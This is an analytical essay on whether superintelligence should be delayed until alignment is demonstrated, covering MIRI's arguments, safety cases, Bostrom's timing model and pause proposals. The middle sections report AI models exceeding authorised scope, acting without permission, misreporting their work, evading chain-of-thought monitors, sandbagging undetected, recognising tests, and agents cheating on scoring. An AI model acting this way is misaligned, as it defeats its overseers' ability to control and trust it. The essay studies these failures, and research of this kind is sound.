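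The central difficulty is that nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real opportunity to take over. A misaligned system that understood its position would behave well until it could take over. In principle, researchers could develop a theory that uses a system's behaviour in training to predict how it would behave with real power. MIRI says researchers are nowhere near having such a theory and could test it under the relevant conditions only once.

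However, developers will build many systems on the way to superintelligence, and some may fail in ways that people survive. The disagreement is about the size of the gap between the most capable system whose failure people would survive and the least capable one whose failure they would not. If the gap is small, experience with the weaker system is good evidence about the stronger one, but the gap could be very large if AI improves itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. A monitored project that raised capability in small steps would narrow the gap, but even a small step might give a system its first real chance of taking over.

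A good safety record would not be enough to show that alignment is ready. As a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the annual risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000. Running thousands of copies would accumulate those years quickly, but it would mostly test the same weights repeatedly, in conditions where the AI could not take over.

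If the first superintelligence were aligned and people let it guard against later ones, much of the accumulating danger might disappear. But people would then depend on that system for their safety, so it would have to stay aligned for as long as they did.

### Whether indifference to humans would be enough

Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity would survive if a superintelligence were indifferent to people. This seems to contradict MIRI, which uses the same word for the superintelligence it fears, one that would care about people no more than builders care about crabgrass on a construction site.

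The two uses describe different systems. Cappelen and colleagues mean one that would not destroy humanity even as a means to something else. MIRI means one that doesn't value human life, and argues that such a system would kill people while pursuing other goals. It could take the energy and materials people need to live. It might kill people because they could build a rival. Waste and heat from its rapidly multiplying machines could also make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI doubts that trade would protect people, and compares them to horses, which humans mostly stopped keeping for work once they had cars.

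Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that wanting power does not imply wanting enough of it to destroy everyone else. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. Advanced systems might also have many goals, including avoiding violence or deferring to people. Svarc argues that predicting destruction requires showing that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is the best strategy even if it destroys humanity.

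Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this point and say they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail. But they note that countries restrain one another partly through the threat of retaliation, which might do little to deter a far more powerful AI. A system would also have more reason to seize power if people kept replacing it, exploiting its work and frustrating its goals.

Svarc has a good answer to the claim that a conflict of goals would automatically lead to extinction. But a gap in the argument for doom is not enough to end a delay, because governments would need positive evidence of safety. Even a system that was reliably indifferent to people would probably not meet the Statement's conditions. A system that ignored people would not be controllable in any useful sense, and voters would have little reason to support building it.

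### Whether alignment is possible at all

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can ever fully control a superintelligence. He says people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. He also argues that certainty is impossible because whatever checks the system may itself be faulty. Even perfect obedience is impossible, he argues, since a system ordered to "Disobey!" cannot comply without contradiction. If Yampolskiy is right, a delay until control is guaranteed would be a permanent ban.

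These arguments are stronger against the possibility of perfect control than against the possibility of reducing the risk to an acceptable level. A chess player cannot predict a top program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Likewise, people might be able to predict that a superintelligence would leave them safe even if they could not predict what it would do. A safe system also would not need to obey every order.

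*The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a computational obstacle to verifying alignment. As AI becomes more capable, its failures could do more damage, so society will demand a smaller chance of failure. But checking would also become harder, and for a highly flexible system, confirming that the alignment error is below any practically useful threshold would take an unmanageable amount of computation. The paper presents this as a trade-off between capability, verifiability and acceptable risk, not as proof that safety is impossible.

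Ordinary software has a similar limit. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can prove that many particular programs will, especially programs designed with a proof in mind. Such results are therefore most discouraging for developers who train an enormous network first and try to verify it afterwards.

### Mathematical proofs and safety cases

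Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell favour designing AI so that people can prove its safety mathematically. The proof would need a model of the relevant part of the world and a precise description of unacceptable outcomes, and would have to show that the system's actions could not lead to those outcomes within the model. A simple, trusted program could check each step, so people might be able to rely on a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it.

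The proof would be only as good as the model and the description. A guarantee that a system will never make any toxin on a list does not protect against a toxin nobody has thought of. MIRI adds that human values may be too complex to specify exactly. Proof is therefore more promising for limited tasks, such as keeping the pressure in a chemical plant within safe bounds, than for a superintelligence acting freely in the world.

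A less demanding standard is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people. For a superintelligence, the main claim might be that the chance of catastrophe is below an agreed figure. Supporting claims would cover the system's goals, its behaviour in tests, the security of its weights and the competence of its builders.

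This format would let critics attack a specific step instead of arguing about safety in general. It would also show that the case that a superintelligence is safe rests almost entirely on evidence about its goals, which is difficult to provide. The developer of a weaker model can argue that it is incapable of great harm, or that other safeguards would contain it, but neither argument would be convincing for a superintelligence.

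Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. A long record of alignment successes could encourage the same mistake.

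### How much risk to accept, and who decides

Any of these standards would leave some risk. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that society takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, yet he leads a company that develops frontier AI.

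Existing safety limits are a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. If humanity accepted extinction at that rate, the total risk over 1,000 years would be almost 10%. Even a one-time 0.001% risk of extinction amounts to an expected 80,000 deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive, without counting the loss of future generations.

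The acceptable level of risk also depends on the alternative. A 1% risk might be reckless if the halt could safely continue, but reasonable if a secret project was about to build a superintelligence with a 50% risk. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may face such a choice.

A rule that considers each step separately could allow too much risk in total. In a commentary to which Cappelen and colleagues reply, Kate Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If danger builds up slowly, the principle might not rule out any single step. A hundred upgrades with a 0.1% risk each would together carry a risk of nearly 10%. Governments could avoid this by limiting the total risk and counting each upgrade against the limit.

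Expert consensus is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 90% of experts put the risk at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. Many people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate is 5.1%. The average would fall below 1% only if the dissenters made up less than 2% of the group. The result would therefore depend heavily on who counted as an expert, and many of the best-qualified people work for companies that would profit from a decision to proceed.

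Scientists can estimate the danger, but scientific expertise cannot settle how much danger other people should have to accept. The Statement's second condition requires strong public support, but it does not define "strong" or specify which countries' citizens count. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would presumably decide together when to end the halt. People in every other country would also bear the risk, and China's government does not have to win competitive elections.

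## How close alignment research is to that standard

Anthropic and OpenAI do not claim to know how to align a superintelligence. Their published safety assessments of their current models are some of the best evidence of how well alignment methods work.

### What a "low" risk rating rests on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It refers readers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026), which deals mainly with two other models. The report argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, and that the company's tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across a model's behaviour. If the tests did miss it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

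Governments deciding whether to end a halt could not reuse most of this argument, because a superintelligence could act in secret and might get past any safeguard. They would have to rely on the claim that no severe misalignment remains hidden. Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and those models' test results. It thinks the experiments and the training review each make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. If models behaved well only when people were watching, both the test results and the record of earlier models would be misleading.

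Anthropic had called the risk "very low" until that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore partly reflects the company's uncertainty, and a few unexpected incidents were enough to change it.

Opus 5.5 also got the best score of any model up to then on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the testing still has limits. One limit is that even a perfect record on thousands of scenarios could not establish a failure rate low enough for a superintelligence.

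### Whether models stay within their authority

An aligned system would have to respect limits on what it may do, even when breaking them would help it finish a task. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

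According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute ranked the two models the other way round. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through software or services it depends on.

Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer can train a model to avoid a known failure without removing the tendency behind it. The institute's result is more useful for judging readiness because OpenAI did not design that test around a failure it had already studied.

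OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on the company's own tests. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on scope, authorisation and communication with users (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

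The decision is good evidence that tests can catch some problems and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of them. It is also evidence against the idea that alignment carries over from one generation to the next, since OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model less than a month earlier. A possible reason, based on Jain's account, is that a more persistent model finishes more tasks but may be less likely to stop at a boundary.

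### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

Today's leading models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers check it for signs of bad intentions, mostly with the help of other AI systems. In a paper they co-authored in 2025, several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and stresses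 that most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors.

OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a less readable model might also get fewer flags without behaving any better. For example, if each model seriously misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags. Astra also took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, so some of the improvement is probably real, though it is impossible to tell how much from the number of flags alone.

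A related problem is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and apply rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

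That would be a thirtyfold improvement if the tests were representative. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this became more common with further training. When Schoen and colleagues strengthened this belief in the reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they weakened it, the models took more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

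Evaluation awareness weakens every result that depends on good behaviour, including Anthropic's audit scores, and Anthropic lists it as a limitation of its risk assessment. It also makes the loss of readable reasoning more serious. Apollo and OpenAI discovered much of the problem by reading what the models wrote. If a future model recognises a test without writing that down, its developers will need another way to find out, such as examining its internal computations. OpenAI similarly concludes that auditing methods need to look beyond written reasoning.

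### AI systems as alignment researchers

The most encouraging result of 2026 concerns who does the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find ways of correcting faults in other models. The paper version has a narrower and more accurate title: *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It covers ten failures for which researchers already have tests:

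| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
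| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A monitoring agent checked their code before each run.

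The score measures how far a method closes the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model passed 60% of a test before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap (30 of 40 percentage points). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

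Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to exploit the tests they were optimising for.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. The best AI method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

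Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the top one would typically look about five points better than it was. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better, with more time and stronger incentives. The experiment is better evidence for having people choose the tests, AI search for promising methods, and people refine them.

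The search is cheap. At the paper's estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of one human researcher cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But both sets of agents had read the same human research, and for each failure they tended to settle on an established technique. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

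A monitor identified attempts by agents to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while others imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that the paper reports came from these attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra is evidence that this may not last.

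A further experiment came closer to the task that matters for superintelligence, which is getting a weaker system to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

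### Whether AI could do the rest

The laboratories argue that if AI increasingly does the work of building more capable models, human safety researchers will fall behind unless AI helps them too. Anthropic also expects that Claude may eventually become better at alignment research than any person, and might then align its own successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an earlier project on how weaker models can supervise the training of stronger ones. Anthropic's agents also outperformed human researchers on that project, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*.

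Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has defended this approach for years. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever launched a project at OpenAI to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Under this plan, people would need to align only a system about as good at the research as they are, and many copies of it would then work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike also argues that judging a solution is usually easier than inventing one, so people could supervise work they could not have done themselves.

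In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI object to relying on AI to solve alignment. They argue that an AI able to solve such a hard problem would itself be dangerous, and people would have to trust it before they had a solution. A weaker AI would be safer but might not be able to help enough. Leike would reply that human researchers can make progress on alignment without being superintelligent, so an AI could too. That is a good answer if the problem needs a lot of ordinary research, but a much weaker one if it needs insights beyond any people have had so far.

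MIRI's doubts about whether people can recognise a solution are harder to answer. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 proposals for aligning a superintelligence, one of which works, and human judges accept a working proposal 90% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. On average they will accept 0.9 working proposals and about five flawed ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 15% chance of working. If the judges accepted only 0.5% of flawed proposals, the chance would rise to about 65%. Producing more proposals would not improve these odds unless the proposals or the judges also got better.

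*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) shows that automating alignment research could be dangerous even if the AIs doing it don't try to sabotage it. Alignment research includes vague tasks on which people cannot easily tell good work from bad. The AIs could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

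Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose failures with established tests partly to avoid the problem, and say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because serious failures might appear only in tasks that last for days, which take much longer to test. They suggest training AI to predict rare failures and which experiments will work, but nobody has shown that such predictions would be reliable enough for a superintelligence.

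### Two readings of the same evidence

Leike's *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026) is a strong statement of the optimists' view. Developers have become much better at measuring and reducing misaligned behaviour, and newer models have generally done better on these measures. Today's models understand ordinary human wishes well and usually act on them, whereas ten years ago it was reasonable to fear that an AI would misunderstand them. If researchers can keep finding and fixing faults as models improve, they may never have to solve the whole problem at once.

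Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who studies how alignment can fail, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the hardest parts have yet to arrive. They include supervising systems whose work people cannot judge, and making sure that good behaviour in training reflects good goals. He is hopeful about research on these problems, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether people can solve them in time.

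Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. Engineers cannot repair most probes after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a secure system must withstand attackers who search for a weak point. They think aligning a superintelligence combines all three difficulties. They also think today's researchers resemble alchemists, who had useful recipes but no theory of why they worked. On this view, better behaviour in current models is welcome but is weak evidence about the goals of a much more capable system.

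Mowshowitz is less absolute in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He thinks alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the overall danger is growing. The lack of a disaster so far reassures him only a little.

Good test results do not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Suppose an optimist would have given current models a 95% chance of doing well on alignment tests, and a pessimist an 80% chance. Someone who started undecided between them should be only 54% confident that the optimist is right after seeing good results (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Better evidence would come from testing predictions on which the two sides differ, such as how a model will behave when it gains a new ability or believes that nobody is watching.

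### The gap to superintelligence

All this evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. The automated researchers developed their methods on five small models with at most about seven billion parameters each, far fewer than a leading system has. A later run applied the approach to a model with 72 billion parameters and again reduced all ten failures, but that model was also far less capable than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic judges that even Opus 5.5 remains far from being able to replace the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the most powerful in the world, but it is not superintelligent either.

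Tests on these systems cannot recreate a superintelligence's first real chance of taking power. A superintelligence would probably run as many cooperating copies. Anthropic's researchers found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a test of one copy might overstate how aligned the copies would be when working together.

Researchers could narrow the gap by using their theories to predict how each new model will behave before they test it. A long series of correct predictions, across large increases in capability, would be much stronger evidence than good test scores. Current practice is far from this, as OpenAI had already planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests found the problems. Even a theory that has predicted well might fail when it matters most, and Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that both abilities and dangerous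 tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

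## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so the case for a delay depends on what people would do with the extra years. A halt could make superintelligence much safer or more dangerous, depending on how well it is designed and run.

### How a delay could lower the risk

A delay would give researchers longer to work on alignment. Hiring more people now is not a full substitute, because a theory may need years of criticism before anyone finds the flaw in it.

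Governments could use the time to train inspectors, write safety standards and decide who should control the technology. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, suggests that the world could be better prepared after a few decades. The public might understand AI better, the burden of proof might shift, and lie detectors or monitoring methods that protect privacy might be in wide use.

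A halt would also weaken the pressure on rivals to skip precautions, provided each could verify that the others had stopped. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the scenario, says in Axios' *First look* that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Some safety research requires stronger models, however, and researchers can't study those models if a halt prevents companies from building them. If the most useful experiments require a system close to AGI, researchers might learn less from ten years of work on weaker models than from one year with such a system.

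Computing power that builds up unused during a halt is another danger. Suppose governments stop large training runs but let companies keep making chips and improving algorithms. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, it will cost about 1/900 as much after five years (3.9⁵ ≈ 900). The first model trained after the halt could then be far more capable than any people had learned to handle. Researchers call this an overhang, and a treaty can limit it only by also restricting chips and research.

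A partial halt can also give less careful developers time to catch up. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a year's pause would cut that to 15%. If the pause also created a 30% chance that a reckless rival finished first with a system that carried a 50% risk, the total risk would be 25.5% (0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 50%), higher than if the company hadn't paused.

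### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to wait from the point of view of people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

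In his simplest version, the choice is between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People have an average of 40 years left if it is never launched. If the launch succeeds, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

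The more realistic version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. It uses four quantities:

- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the annual death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the launch happens after t years, the expected number of years a person has left is

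E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay that makes the total largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays, in years:

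| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, waiting 7.3 years would cut it to just under 10%, and about 17% of the people now alive would die in the meantime. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk. A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly. But when it improves very slowly, people die faster than the risk falls, so in the model, launching at once is better even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

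The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a steady death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 62 million a year. The steady rate gives the right average lifespan but doesn't reflect that most people die old. With a death rate close to the real one, the best delay in the same example rises from seven years to about twelve.

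Bostrom adds several refinements, most of which change the delays only modestly. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries then count for less. A 3% annual discount, for example, lengthens it from 7.3 years to 7.8. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens the wait, while expecting a better life afterwards, as well as a longer one, shortens it. The best date is earlier for people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and may not live through a long delay. Bostrom therefore argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

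### Why he would pause late

In the model so far, every year of safety research is equally useful, but Bostrom doubts that this is true. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study AGI itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that.

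An example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the risk is 40%, falls by 3% a year before AGI exists, and halves in the first year afterwards. Pausing for a year before AGI exists lowers the risk to 38.8%, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so the average person's chance of living to benefit falls from 60% to 59.7%. Pausing for a year once AGI exists raises that chance to 78%.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after reaching AGI lasts from a few months to a few years. It can also be worth reaching AGI sooner, and he sums up the combination as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

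He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time its risk has fallen by another fifth. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Relying on them also means assuming that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, which is doubtful if models can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

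The effects of a pause also depend on who carries it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military projects and so push the work into secret programmes. A worldwide ban could avoid that problem if inspections worked, but it would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent or helping to create a totalitarian system. Bostrom says his calculations do not on their own justify any particular policy.

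### Future generations and consent

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally anyway. He finds it strange that Bostrom counts only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier papers helped found longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. He also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was mad, and that the average person's answer would not be 95%, 20%, or even 1%.

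He also objects on grounds of consent, arguing that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which he says might be too much. A launch would impose a new danger on everyone, including people who don't want to live for centuries, so it is not equivalent to a delay, even though nobody has consented to the deaths a delay would allow either.

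Readers who commented on the paper online found other weaknesses. Death is the worst outcome in the model, but a few people who controlled a superintelligence could condemn everyone else to something worse. The model also assumes that everyone would live longer. One reader pointed out that Bostrom defines the risk more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, the 97% threshold would justify killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Adding a typical degree of risk aversion lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

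Bostrom answered some of these critics. He considers the person-affecting view a plausible part of a more complex view, though not the whole truth, and therefore worth studying separately. He added that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. He also thinks that love of one's parents and grandparents roughly balances love of one's children and grandchildren, which favours waiting.

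That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the results change a lot once future people count. One reader adjusted the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, and the third column below applies that idea. In the last column, the only goal is to maximise humanity's chance of a long future, regardless of anyone's lifespan. This column uses an illustrative 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI ends that future during the wait.

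| Risk today and how fast it falls | Only people now alive count | They give up a tenth of their life expectancy | Only humanity's long future counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 20% a year | 3 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 50%, falling 20% a year | 7 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| 80%, falling 5% a year | 18 years | 31 years | 73 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | 0 years | 7 years | 170 years |

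In the second row, giving up a tenth of life expectancy lowers the risk at launch from just under 10% to less than 2%. The two views differ most in the last row, where one favours launching immediately and the other waiting until almost 2200. Bostrom had planned to analyse the question with future generations included, but he set that work aside and says he may never finish it. The paper therefore mainly shows what follows if only people now alive count.

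### Stopping before the danger is visible

A late pause works only if somebody recognises the right moment to stop. Scher and colleagues would halt development much earlier, partly because developers might not notice a dangerous threshold until they had crossed it. The economist Jakub Growiec also urges an early stop for the same reason.

The evidence from 2026 supports their concern. METR's findings at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who follow the subject closely. Stopping just before superintelligence would require better judgement than theirs, perhaps while AI was advancing even faster.

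A late pause would also be harder to carry out than an early one, because the systems involved would be more tempting to use and to steal. The leading developer would have to leave the most valuable system in history unused while its rivals were perhaps months behind, and keep spies from stealing the weights.

Whether to halt early or wait depends on how likely developers are to stop in time. Suppose the risk is 40%, and an early halt would lower it to 30% and a late one to 20%. If the chance that developers manage the late halt is q, relying on it leaves an average risk of 40% − 20% × q. This is lower than the early halt's 30% only if q is above one half.

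Bostrom makes a good argument against pausing early, which is that people who see no benefit from the first pause may refuse to pause again when it matters. This would have been a serious problem in 2023, when the most capable models could do little research on their own. It is a smaller problem now that models contribute substantially to building their successors.

### Six months, ten years or several decades

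Proposals for a delay differ mainly in how many governments and companies would have to cooperate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need and how much time they would provide for safety work. The table compares these plans with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
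| Pause by the United States alone (MIRI's estimate) | The American government | About 6 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | The American government | 1–3 years |
| US–Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement (MIRI's estimate) | Two governments | A couple of years |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Many governments | 10 years |
| *AI 2040*, main plan | The United States, China and other major powers | About 10 years |
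| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States, China and nearly every other country | Potentially decades |
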